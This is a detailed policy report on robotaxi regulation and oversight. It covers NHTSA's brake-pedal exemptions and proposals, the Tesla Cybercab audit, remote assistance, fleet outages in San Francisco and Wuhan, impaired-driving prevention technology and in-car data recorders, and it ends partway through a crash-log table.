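An exemption lets a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 non-compliant cars a year for a limited time. Waymo's current fleet doesn't need one because its cars keep their driving controls. Passengers may not touch those controls, so they have no more power to drive the car than passengers in a Zoox, which has no steering wheel.

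### How Zoox got its exemptions

In July 2022 Zoox announced that it had certified its robotaxi as meeting every federal standard. NHTSA investigated and in December 2024 reported several apparent violations, according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025). In a letter to the agency, Zoox said it had certified the cars in good faith, "under a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards.

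On 6 August 2025 NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption to demonstrate its robotaxis on public roads, as Transport Topics' *NHTSA Exempts Amazon's Steering-Wheel-Free Zoox Robotaxi* reported. Its conditions barred Zoox from selling the cars or charging for rides. Zoox applied for a commercial exemption later that month.

NHTSA (2026) granted the commercial exemption from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. It covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility, lamps and windscreen wipers. InsideEVs notes that Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, sought an exemption for its own shuttle without controls but never received one.

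To grant the exemption, NHTSA had to accept that complying with the standards would prevent Zoox from selling a car that is at least as safe overall as a compliant one. The agency therefore thinks a car can be just as safe without a brake pedal. But its judgement covers the whole car, so it doesn't show that removing the pedal makes a car safer.

NHTSA also kept close control over the fleet. Zoox needs separate authorisations to operate, which the agency can widen as the technology matures. All remote operators must be in the United States, and Zoox must publish maps of where it operates. Carrier Management (2026) reports that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems. That same month, Zoox had recalled its cars over their failure to identify smoke.

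### The proposal to drop the pedal

On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed to require a foot brake only in vehicles that have manual driving controls. A car designed never to have a human driver would also need no hand or foot control for its parking brake. NHTSA stresses in its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, that automated cars with manual controls must still meet all existing requirements.

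Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that every car would still have to stop within the same distance. Inspectors now measure that distance from the moment a foot presses the pedal. In a car without a pedal, they would measure from the moment the automated system sends its electronic command to brake. Equipment on board, rather than a signal from outside, would have to control the brakes. A brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat, because passengers might need it to decide whether to ride.

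NHTSA did not propose giving passengers anything in place of the brake pedal. *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes a footnote in which the agency "is taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to stop the car. The agency would rely for now on its power to act against safety defects, and later on performance standards it has not yet written. The European Union already requires fully automated vehicles to let occupants request a stop.

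The Brake Report (2026) counted 61 comments before the comment period closed on 26 August. In October NHTSA proposed similar changes for turn-signal and hazard-light controls. The agency says that manufacturers may no longer need individual exemptions once it finishes these revisions, which would also free them from the limit of 2,500 cars a year. Until then the old requirements remain in force.

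### The Cybercab and the word "applicable"

Tesla put the Cybercab into commercial service without waiting for the new rule or applying for an exemption. More than 40 of the cars entered service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích* (2026). NHTSA opened an audit the same day. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit's opening document, gives the number of cars as about 1,000 and includes Tesla's statement that they meet "all applicable" standards.

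An exemption would be of little use to Tesla because it would cover only 2,500 cars a year, and Elon Musk plans to build millions of Cybercabs, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Tesla therefore argues that the car already complies. NHTSA is examining how far this argument depends on Tesla's own decision that some requirements do not apply to a car without a driver.

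On 10 September NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests, with an affidavit from a responsible officer. According to CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026), the agency wants to know, among other things, how a car with no foot control meets the foot-control requirement and whether Tesla relied on temporarily attached controls to certify it. If Tesla did, removing them may have broken the federal ban on disabling required safety equipment.

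Some Cybercabs have a steering wheel and pedals for testing, according to a Tesla guide quoted in Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026). This does not show that Tesla used those cars for certification. The same article gives Tesla's maximum penalty as $139 million.

Tesla asked for eight more weeks and received one month, until 30 October. It replied, but Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version is a single sentence stating that the entire file is confidential. In early December the audit still appeared to be open.

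On the public record, Tesla's position looks weak. The standard is plainly worded, and NHTSA told Google in 2016 that it could not remove the requirement by interpretation. Zoox also certified a car without controls, but ended up asking for an exemption. NHTSA would hardly need to amend the rule if it did not cover such cars. Tesla could argue that a rule about a driver's foot makes no sense in a car without a driver, and NHTSA largely concedes this in its own proposal, but that is a reason to change the rule, which NHTSA has not yet done.

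If Tesla loses, it may still be able to get an exemption for the cars it has built. NHTSA has announced a rule that would let its administrator extend exemptions to vehicles made before the exemption took effect.

### What a passenger might do with the controls

The case for removing the controls is that passengers may misuse them. A robotaxi passenger may be a child, drunk or otherwise unable to drive. Even a good driver may misread a manoeuvre and grab the wheel, for example when the car moves left to pass a cyclist she has not seen. Sidley and Crowell both mention the danger that someone presses a pedal and interferes with the automated system. This could happen by accident, since a brake pedal in the footwell of a taxi is easy to kick.

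Controls also tempt people to drive when they shouldn't. Someone who called a driverless car because he had been drinking might decide halfway home to take over because he thinks he can drive faster. A company can forbid this and stop the ride if he tries, as Waymo does, but removing the controls makes it impossible.

Drivers make serious mistakes with pedals even when they are supposed to be driving. On 4 December 2026 NHTSA rejected a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas over sudden acceleration. According to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*, the agency found that the likely cause was driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal. A passenger who has not driven for years would probably do no better. But this is mainly an argument against the accelerator, since nobody can press it by mistake in a car that has only a brake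 pedal. Federal law doesn't require manufacturers to fit an accelerator.

### When the software is wrong

One argument for keeping some human control is that the automated system may not recognise a fault, as with the Zoox cars and smoke. A second system with similar sensors or software may make the same mistake, but a person is more likely to notice what the first system missed.

A steering wheel is also useful after the car has stopped. If a car with a wheel stalls across a junction, a police officer or a company employee may be able to drive it away. Without a wheel, the car's software or a remote driver has to move it, or someone has to tow it. That can take much longer and may hold up an ambulance behind it.

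Many passengers would also feel safer with a brake pedal, even if they never used it, and may accept a small added risk for that. But their choice affects people outside the car too, since a needless stop can cause a crash with the car behind.

### Seconds or minutes

Takeover experiments give some idea of when a passenger could help. Suppose a child steps into the road 20 metres in front of a robotaxi travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second. Braking hard at 8 m/s², the car needs 11.2 metres to stop, which leaves 8.8 metres, so a passenger would have to press the brake within 0.65 seconds. No group in the 129 takeover studies averaged a time that fast, even though participants usually had an alert and knew that they might have to drive. A passenger reading her phone would not look up before the car reached the child.

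At low speed, a passenger may have time to brake. One of the first Cybercab crashes in Austin happened at no more than 3 mph with a passenger on board. The car drove over a raised concrete edge in a car park, crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). At that speed, the car would have travelled about 3.6 metres during an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, then stopped almost at once when braked. A passenger who reacted to the first bump might have stopped it on the pavement.

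Even the slowest person in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, who needed 25.7 seconds to take control, would have had enough time in Mike Johns's Waymo as it circled a car park. A car circling at 10 mph travels about 115 metres in that time and probably harms nobody.

The table compares what a passenger who can drive could achieve with only a stop control and with a full set of driving controls. Many passengers cannot drive.

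| Failure | Time to act | Stop control only | Steering wheel and pedals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child steps out 20 m ahead at 30 mph | 1.5 s before the car reaches the child | Almost certainly too late | Almost certainly too late |
| The car heads for smoke or standing water | Perhaps several seconds | Can stop short of it | Can stop short of it or turn away |
| The car has entered a work zone at speed | Seconds to a minute | Stops it, perhaps among the workers | May drive it out, or make things worse |
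| The car circles a car park | Minutes | Ends the circling | Ends the circling and completes the trip |
| The car has stalled in a live lane | Minutes, if nobody hits it | No use | May move it, if the steering and motor still work |

In these cases where a passenger could help, stopping the car usually achieves most of what driving it would. The steering wheel clearly helps more mainly when the car is already stationary, and then someone other than the passenger could use it.

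Whether a control is worth keeping also depends on how often passengers would use it needlessly. The real rates are unknown, but suppose passengers intervened needlessly on one trip in 10,000 and prevented harm on one trip in 100,000. The control would then be worth having only if a useful intervention prevented more than ten times the harm that a needless one caused. A stop control on a slow street might pass that test, because a needless stop there usually causes only a delay. A steering wheel would be less likely to pass, since one wrong pull can send the car into oncoming traffic. Companies that already offer stop buttons could help establish the real rates by publishing how often passengers press them and why.

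### A brake without a steering wheel

A stop control that leaves the steering to the car therefore seems the best option for passengers. WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* describes two versions from AVSC's recommendations. With an emergency stop, the passenger tells the car to make a controlled stop, and the company may restart it afterwards. With an emergency call, the passenger asks the company for help, and its staff decide whether to reroute the car or pull it over. Only the emergency stop still works if the connection is down or the staff misjudge the situation.

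An emergency stop button does nothing if its command depends on software that has frozen. Smiley argues in *Going in circles*, a commentary on the Johns ride, that a stop button would have a serious design flaw if it needed the internet or stopped working when the car lost power. Smiley assumes that the Waymo's buttons had failed, which is doubtful, but the point about design is sound. The button therefore needs its own path to a backup system that can steer and brake.

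The car must then stay where it is. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommends a way of holding the car still that works even if the car loses power, and suggests warning passengers that other vehicles may be passing close by. NHTSA's braking proposal would help hold the car without power, because it keeps the requirement that a parking brake stay engaged by mechanical means alone and hold the car for five minutes on a 20 percent slope.

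NHTSA could require an emergency stop control for passengers when it drops the brake pedal requirement. It has reasons to wait, since companies disagree about how the car should respond to such a control, and a rule written now might lock in a poor design. But if NHTSA drops the pedal requirement first, a manufacturer could lawfully sell a car that passengers have no direct way to stop. NHTSA could avoid most of this problem by requiring an emergency stop that works without an outside connection and letting the manufacturer decide how the car carries it out.

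### Controls that stay locked away

The controls for moving a stranded car can be kept out of passengers' reach. The car could carry a folding steering wheel behind a locked panel, or a socket for a handheld controller that works only at walking pace. Engineers can fit driving controls to a car designed to operate without them, as Google did with its removable controls and Tesla did with its test cars.

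Stowed controls would add cost and another part that could break. They would also be useless if the fault that stranded the car had disabled its steering or motor. NHTSA's proposal may discourage them too, because it distinguishes cars with manual driving controls from cars without them. A wheel that an occupant could unfold might therefore bring back the requirement for a foot brake. The agency could make an exception for controls that work only at very low speed and that passengers cannot unlock.

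If the controls are locked, someone also has to be able to unlock them. If every police car carries the same key, thieves will soon have it, but if only the company can unlock the controls, a responder at a blocked junction has to wait for its staff to answer the phone.

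## Who outside the driver's seat can stop the car?

When a robotaxi stalls across a junction, the first people able to respond are often remote company staff, possibly in another country. Police and firefighters can also stop or move the car. In some cars, the manufacturer can do so over the mobile network, and a hacker might be able to as well. An American law also aims to make new cars prevent drunk people from driving, without anyone outside the car intervening.

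### Advice from a distance

In February 2026 the American senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its remote staff can only advise. The lorry sends a question, a person answers, and the automated driving system determines whether and how to act on the answer.

Motional, a robotaxi developer, gave Markey an example in which one of its cars meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area, stops, and sends its proposed plan to a remote agent. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as changing lanes twice to get around the blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and stays where it is if something is in the way.

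Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. About half of its agents are in the Philippines, but a specialist team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. Waymo says that advice reaches the car within seconds on average, and that the car's software has usually found a solution before the agent answers.

A few remote agents can serve many cars because they don't watch the cars. An agent responds to one car's request, then returns to a pool to wait for the next. A car sends no request if its software hasn't detected a problem, so remote assistance does little about smoke that the software fails to identify unless a passenger or someone in the street calls.

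Markey (2026) complained to NHTSA that the companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, and asked the agency to investigate. Waymo had argued that the raw number of requests is not material, since its cars resolve most of them alone. That is a reasonable point about how well the cars drive, but the number still matters for staffing, because a car that stops to wait for an answer may block the road.

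### Driving from a distance

Remote driving is harder than remote assistance because the person has to react to traffic through a video link. May Mobility, which doesn't allow remote driving, reports a delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds between its vehicles and its assistance centre. A car driven remotely at 30 mph, with a delay of 140 milliseconds each way, would travel almost 4 metres while the picture went out and the command came back, and another 13 metres if the remote driver took a second to react.

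A mobile connection can also freeze. During a two-second freeze, a car travels 27 metres at 30 mph, 9 metres at 10 mph and less than 2 metres at 2 mph. This helps explain why the companies that let staff move a car allow it only at very low speed.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Limits the company gives |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | If nobody answers, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway |
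| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a manoeuvre | The car can reject, adjust or delay it |
| Nuro | Give limited input | Total delay of "a few hundred milliseconds"; the car makes itself safe if the link fails |
| Waymo | Advise; prompt a stopped car to creep onto the hard shoulder | 2 mph for a short distance; never used outside training |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, or drive it as a last resort | Staff can take over only at 2 mph or less, and drive at no more than 10 mph |

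Tesla says that remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for its field staff or a first responder. This partly makes up for the Cybercab's lack of a steering wheel. But remote driving needs far more staff than remote advice, because a driver has to give one car full attention while it moves, so a company could hardly clear a hundred stalled cars this way in a few minutes.

### When police need the car out of the way

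California requires companies that run driverless cars to give the emergency services a plan for dealing with the cars. The plan must explain how to reach remote staff, how to tell whether the automation is on, how to switch it off, and how to get the car off the road.

A police officer usually starts by calling the company's emergency line or speaking to its staff through the car. The staff look through the car's cameras, hold it still and unlock the doors. If the car has a steering wheel, they can help the officer switch it to manual driving, and the officer then drives it away. If it has no steering wheel, the company has to move it remotely or send someone to recover it.

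An officer can often stop a robotaxi simply by standing in front of it, but getting it to leave is harder. A firefighter whose engine is stuck behind one may not have time to make a phone call, and several blocked junctions could require several calls.

A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets emergency officials close an area to driverless cars electronically. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This should work better than asking for cars to be moved one at a time, although a car that has already stalled can't leave.

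NHTSA wants driverless cars to avoid interfering with first responders in the first place. On 8 July 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of such interference. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) lists cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and told companies to focus their resources on a fix immediately. He said NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

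The letter names no company and sets no performance test. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) connects it with several incidents involving Waymos. Human drivers who obstruct an emergency crew risk a fine or jail, but Axios points out that it is unclear how NHTSA would punish a company for the same thing. The agency can press for a recall if it finds a safety defect, as it can with any car, but a recall would not help an ambulance that has already been blocked.

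### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power failure put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and the company later said the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm what they had detected, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars stood at junctions, traffic backed up behind them, and Waymo suspended the service. People had to move more than 60 of the cars.

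Suppose 800 cars send a request in the same minute, each request takes an agent 30 seconds, and all 70 agents are free. The agents can answer 140 requests a minute, so the last car in the queue waits almost six minutes. By then the first cars have reached another dark junction and may be sending new requests.

Asking for confirmation is sensible when one traffic light fails, but it worked badly here because many cars needed the same few people at once. Hiring enough staff for the worst day of the year would be expensive. Waymo instead said it would give its cars information about regional power failures, so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the lights are out. That reduces the dependence on staff, but only in a kind of emergency the company has now seen.

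### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

At around 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu began stopping in the streets of Wuhan. Police said more than 100 stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Several collisions followed, Carscoops reports, but police recorded no injuries.

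The doors opened, but some passengers were too frightened to get out and called the police. Local media put the longest waits at nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. One passenger was promised staff within five minutes on a screen, waited ten, then pressed the overhead SOS button and reached an agent within seconds. The agent blamed a network fault and offered a refund, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another passenger told the journalist Zeyi Yang, quoted by Carscoops, that it took her 30 minutes to get through to the company.

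Two explanations have since appeared. The first is that Baidu's own engineers stopped the cars. According to NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, which credits Nikkei Asia and Reuters, investigators' preliminary conclusion is that an engineer ordered moving cars, without authorisation, to stop where they were and collect data. Carscoops attributes a similar account to an unnamed source and puts the number of cars at about 200.

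The second explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers, so they stopped in place as a minimal risk manoeuvre. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, gives this explanation without citing a source. It fits what the customer-service agent told the passenger, but the agent may not have known the real cause.

The first account has somewhat better support because it traces back to reporting on the investigation itself. But neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause by late July, though the investigators' final report was due by the end of May, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Baidu had still not commented in September, according to FintecDaily.

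The fix depends on which explanation is right. If an engineer's command stopped the fleet, Baidu needs to restrict who can send one, require a second person's approval and test it on a few cars first. If a lost connection stopped the cars, they must be able to reach the roadside on their own. In either case, the cars stopped in live traffic when they should have tried to reach a safer place.

In April the authorities suspended new robotaxi licences (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026) and told eight companies to inspect their systems. Licensing resumed gradually after an industry-wide review ended in late June, and by August Baidu's cars were taking passengers again in Wuhan's outer districts. A draft of China's mandatory safety standard, completed in June, requires an automated driving system to cope by itself when communications are unstable or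 remote assistance fails. That rule would address the second explanation but not necessarily the first, because a car with a perfect connection can still receive a bad order.

### The car that refuses its driver

Section 24220 of the 2021 US infrastructure law concerns ordinary cars with a human driver. It directs NHTSA to write a safety standard requiring new passenger cars to have "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology". The equipment must work passively, without the driver having to do anything such as blow into a tube. It may monitor driving for signs of impairment, measure whether blood alcohol is above the legal limit, or do both. If it detects impairment or blood alcohol above the limit, it must be able to "prevent or limit" the operation of the car.

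The section, which critics call a kill-switch law, doesn't require a remote connection or give police or manufacturers any power to stop a car. It also doesn't apply to cars already on the road. But critics are right that it requires a car that can prevent someone from driving based on a computer's assessment of them. Its definition of the technology includes no way for a sober driver to challenge a mistake.

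In January 2026 the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to block funding for the requirement, according to The Dallas Express' *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired*. The requirement therefore stands, but it does not bind carmakers until NHTSA issues the standard. The law set a deadline of November 2024 for the standard, with a possible extension of up to three years, but by February 2026 the agency had not proposed one.

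NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, explains the delay. The agency had found no product on sale that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. A public-private programme has been developing breath and touch sensors since 2008. In the previous report, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), NHTSA expected manufacturers to be able to license a breath sensor by the end of 2025, but the 2026 report still describes the sensors as not ready for cars sold to the public. Cameras like those that check attention in Level 2 cars might detect drunkenness from a driver's eyes and face, but that method is also at an early stage.

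NHTSA also has not decided what the car should do when it detects alcohol. If the car has not set off, it can stay parked, which the agency thinks would probably work. Stopping a moving car in its lane could get it hit by another vehicle and, according to the 2024 report, could strand a drunk person somewhere unfamiliar.

### What 99.9 percent accuracy would mean

Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA warns that even an impairment-detection system that is right 99.9 percent of the time could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors annually. These errors include stopping or restricting sober drivers and letting impaired drivers through.

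An error rate of 0.1 percent across 227 billion trips would produce 227 million errors, well above NHTSA's range of 1 million to 99 million. That range would require between 1 billion and 99 billion trips, and NHTSA does not explain which trips it counted. It cannot have counted only drunk trips, because the report cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, and 0.1 percent of those is 127,000.

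NHTSA may have had in mind the early years of the rule, when few cars would have the equipment. If those cars made a twentieth of all trips, there would be about 11 million errors a year. The agency may also have assumed that errors occur mainly among people who have been drinking and are close to the limit, the group for which it calls today's error rate unacceptably high. Both explanations are guesses. If every car had the equipment and every trip carried the same 0.1 percent risk, the right figure would be 227 million a year.

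The table assumes that the system is 99.9 percent accurate for sober and impaired drivers alike.

| Driver | Trips a year | Car stops or restricts the driver | Car lets the driver go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 127 million | 126.9 million | 0.1 million |
| Not impaired | 226.9 billion | 226.9 million | 226.6 billion |

Almost two-thirds of the drivers the car stopped would be sober. On these figures, only about one trip in 1,800 involves an impaired driver, so even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces more false alarms than there are drunk trips. The average American driver would be wrongly refused about once a year, but someone whose eyes or driving style the system misreads might be refused every week. To keep wrongful refusals below a million a year, the system could make no more than one such error in about 227,000 trips.

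The technology could also save many lives. In 2023, 12,429 people died in American crashes involving a driver at or above the legal alcohol limit. If the technology prevented half of those deaths, there would be about 36,500 wrongful refusals for each life saved. Many people would accept that if a refusal meant waiting a minute and trying again, but fewer would if it meant spending a night in a freezing car park or being unable to drive away from an attacker.

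NHTSA knows of no technology that claims to come close to 99.9 percent accuracy. Alcohol sensors would also miss some unfit drivers. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), the notice that began the rulemaking, left out drugs because the technology to detect them was too immature. A sensible first rule might therefore require cars to block only drivers far above the alcohol limit, and only before the car moves. It would miss many impaired drivers, but the car would be less likely to refuse a sober one.

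### Stopping a car over the mobile network

Some manufacturers can already immobilise a car remotely. General Motors has long offered a service that slows a stolen car after the owner has reported the theft and police have confirmed that they can see the car. The car needs only a data connection and software that accepts the command.

In 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, showed that an intruder could do something similar. From miles away, they took over functions of a Jeep Cherokee on a motorway in Missouri while Andy Greenberg, a journalist who had agreed to the test, was driving. They cut the drive to the wheels, and the Jeep slowed with traffic coming up behind it, though Greenberg could still steer. Later, at low speed, they disabled the brakes, which is more worrying because braking is the driver's most useful override. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million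 vehicles to fix the weakness.

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo, tested a Chinese-made Yutong electric bus and a Dutch one inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. It found that Yutong had remote access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics, including to the control system for the battery and power supply. The Dutch bus allowed no comparable access. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop its bus or make it unusable, but could not drive it remotely. Ruter reported no sign that Yutong had ever used its access to stop or disable a bus, and Yutong says it follows the law wherever its vehicles operate.

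The tests show what the connection could be used for, but not whether anyone intends to use it that way. The issue is not particular to China, since any manufacturer that can update the software controlling a car's motor could probably disable the motor too. Manufacturers also use this kind of update to repair dangerous faults, as Tesla did in its Autopilot recall. Cutting the connection altogether would remove a danger that has rarely materialised, but it would also stop companies from making these routine remote repairs.

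A better protection is to limit what a remote command can do. Aurora built its lorries without any remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator, so an intruder who got into the assistance system could only send advice, which the lorry can reject. Tesla allows remote driving, but it makes staff prove their identity with a hardware device, checks the connection first and enforces the 10 mph limit. If that limit held, an intruder could still do harm, but much less than at motorway speed.

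### Who should prevail?

If the commuter is driving her own car, alert and sober, and a command to stop arrives from outside, she should be able to override it. She can see the lorry behind her, which the sender may not be able to see. She also can't tell whether the command came from the police, the manufacturer or an intruder. If the police want her to pull over, they can follow her with their lights on. The case for stopping a car against its driver's will is much stronger before the car has moved, or when the driver has stopped responding. A Level 3 car already handles an unresponsive driver without outside help.

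A robotaxi passenger depends on others to move the car. Stopping usually does less harm than going, but letting any request to stop override any request to go could trap passengers who need to leave. Doug Fulop needed his Waymo to drive away when it stood still for six minutes while a man attacked it, and the passengers stuck on Wuhan's ring road also needed their cars to move.

Emergency responders should usually be able to overrule a passenger about where the car goes, because they are protecting people she may not know about, such as a patient in the ambulance behind her. Company staff have a weaker claim. They may know about a fault that she doesn't, which is a good reason to let them keep a stopped car where it is, but doesn't justify letting them cancel her emergency stop if, for example, her seat is on fire.

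Giving responders priority only helps if staff can recognise a real responder. Anyone can halt a robotaxi by stepping in front of it, and on a slow street such a prank mostly causes delay. Unlocking the doors for an impostor could be far worse, so staff should check who is asking before they unlock them, even if the check delays a genuine officer by a few seconds.

The car should check any order against the surrounding traffic before acting, whoever gives it. German law already requires this when a technical supervisor specifies a manoeuvre, but an order to stop can be just as dangerous as an order to move. If an engineer did halt Baidu's fleet, the cars might, with such a check, have moved to the edge of the ring road before stopping.

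## What do the cameras and recorders in a car capture?

When a Level 3 car crashes just after a handover, the wreck doesn't show whether the person or the automation was steering, bystanders can't tell, and the driver may misremember. In Great Britain, if the car's record confirms that the automated driving system was in control, the company answerable for that system is liable instead of the person in the driver's seat, according to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* by TRL, a British transport research company. APIL, an association of British injury lawyers, expects handovers to become a major source of litigation because injured people have to prove that the car was driving itself. In a driverless car, the system's own data may be the only first-hand record of a collision, according to SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021).

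A record of handovers can be very small, but the same car may have cameras, microphones and a data connection that capture far more about the people inside.

### Measuring, storing and sending

A driver-facing camera can work without storing anything, because the software can discard each image as soon as it has analysed it. Saving images or measurements to memory that survives a loss of power is a separate step, and so is sending them to the manufacturer. The commuter cannot tell which of these steps her car performs just by seeing a camera above the steering wheel.

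Many recorders hold the last few seconds of data in a memory that they constantly overwrite. They save the contents only after a trigger, such as a sudden change in speed. An event data recorder works this way. TRL's *Event Data Recorders* (2025) cautions that these devices are quite different from aircraft black boxes, which keep hours of flight data and cockpit sound.

The table's examples are the Ford Mustang Mach-E, whose recorders the NTSB examined after the San Antonio crash, and Waymo's robotaxis, as Waymo (2026) describes them in its privacy policy.

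| Source | What it keeps | For how long | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-facing camera (Ford) | Gaze direction, pedals, steering angle and one image of the driver | 5 s before a trigger to 1 s after | A module in the car |
| Cabin cameras and microphones (Waymo) | Video during trips; sound during support calls or when the rider turns the microphones on | No fixed period | With the company |
| Outside cameras (Ford) | Images of the road ahead | 2 s before a trigger to 3 s after | A module in the car |
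| Event data recorder (Ford) | Speed, pedals, steering angle, seat belt use | 5 s before a crash, plus the impact | The airbag control module |
| Automated driving data recorder (Regulation 157) | Time-stamped events, without speed or images | About six months of use | The car |
| Data sent to the maker (Ford) | Location, speed, driving mode, alerts | The maker decides | The maker's servers |

In San Antonio these records were incomplete. The module that should have saved the road images and the sensors' detections recorded nothing about the crash, and Ford suggested that it had lost power too suddenly. The same kind of module worked in Philadelphia, where its images showed the stopped car ahead. Under one of Ford's data programmes, the San Antonio car took a reading every second and periodically sent the readings to Ford. They ended five and a half minutes before the crash, perhaps because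 the car had not yet sent the rest. Another programme, which covers randomly selected cars, logged changes in the driver's gaze and in the alerts until six seconds before impact.

That programme also showed the car switching between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise, but Ford's data did not show whether the driver or the system had made each switch, which is the most important fact in a dispute about a handover.

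Ford requires drivers to agree to data sharing when they first activate BlueCruise. They can opt out later and keep the feature, so the system can evidently drive without sharing data.

### A whole trip on video

A robotaxi company has more reasons to record because nobody from the company is in the car. According to Waymo's *Cameras inside the car*, the company uses the cameras to check that cars are clean, find lost items, help in emergencies, enforce the rules and improve the service. Waymo said in 2025 that it also uses the data to train its models and was developing a way for riders to opt out, Gizmodo reported. A spokesperson said the models were not designed to identify individuals and Waymo had no plans to use the data for targeted advertising, according to Digital Trends.

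Waymo also collects the pick-up point, the destination, the route and, if the rider allows it, the phone's precise location. It keeps trip history while the rider's account is active. It promises to keep other personal information no longer than "reasonably necessary", and its listed reasons for keeping some include defending legal claims and improving products. A rider can't tell from this whether video of her from last month still exists.

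NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* quotes Alessandro Acquisti, an information technology professor at MIT, who doubts that passengers fully learn how a company will use the recordings. The security expert Bruce Schneier is less concerned. He compares the cameras to a taxi driver glancing in the mirror, and thinks a company may reasonably want to know who slashed its seats. The comparison works for supervision during the ride, but the cameras also create a recording that can be kept afterward, unlike a driver's glance.

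People outside the car have even less say over what it records than riders, who at least accept the company's terms. A Waymo has as many as 29 cameras, and its outside microphones detect sirens, with safeguards intended to limit how much they record of people's voices. Waymo's *Exercising your privacy rights* offers United Kingdom residents a form for exercising their rights over data from the outside sensors, but a passer-by would first have to realise that a car had filmed her.

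### What Regulation 157 makes the car log

Every Level 3 car approved under Regulation 157 must have an automated driving data recorder. The United Nations text requires an entry for each of these events:

- The system switches on.
- The system switches off, with the reason: the off switch, the driver's steering, or her use of the accelerator or brake while holding the wheel.
- The car issues a takeover request, with the reason: an event known in advance, an unexpected event, a driver who is unavailable, absent or unbuckled, a system failure, an override with the brake or accelerator, or use of the indicator.
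- The car reduces or suppresses the driver's input.
- An emergency manoeuvre starts or ends, or a minimal risk manoeuvre starts.
- The system or the vehicle fails severely.
- The car detects a collision, or something triggers the event data recorder.
- The car starts, completes or aborts a lane change, or starts or ends an intentional crossing of a lane marking. Apart from aborted lane changes, the recorder needs to keep these entries only if they come shortly before certain other events, such as a collision.

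Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second, and investigators must be able to tell which software version was running. The data must survive a crash as severe as those in standard impact tests, and investigators must be able to read them through the car's diagnostic socket even if the main power supply has failed.

When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries first. A footnote equates 2,500 timestamps with six months of use, or about 14 a day. Suppose the commuter uses the system three times on each of her two daily trips, and each use produces an activation, a takeover request and a deactivation. That makes 18 entries a day, which would fill the memory in about 139 days of driving. After a serious crash the car stops adding entries, but after a minor one she may keep driving, and new entries may replace the evidence before anyone makes a claim.

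### A takeover that ends in a crash

Suppose the commuter's car is driving itself at 100 km/h towards roadworks that are missing from its map, and hits a parked works trailer. An investigator reads these entries from the recorder:

| Time | Entry | Reason recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 17:31:40 | System switched on | |
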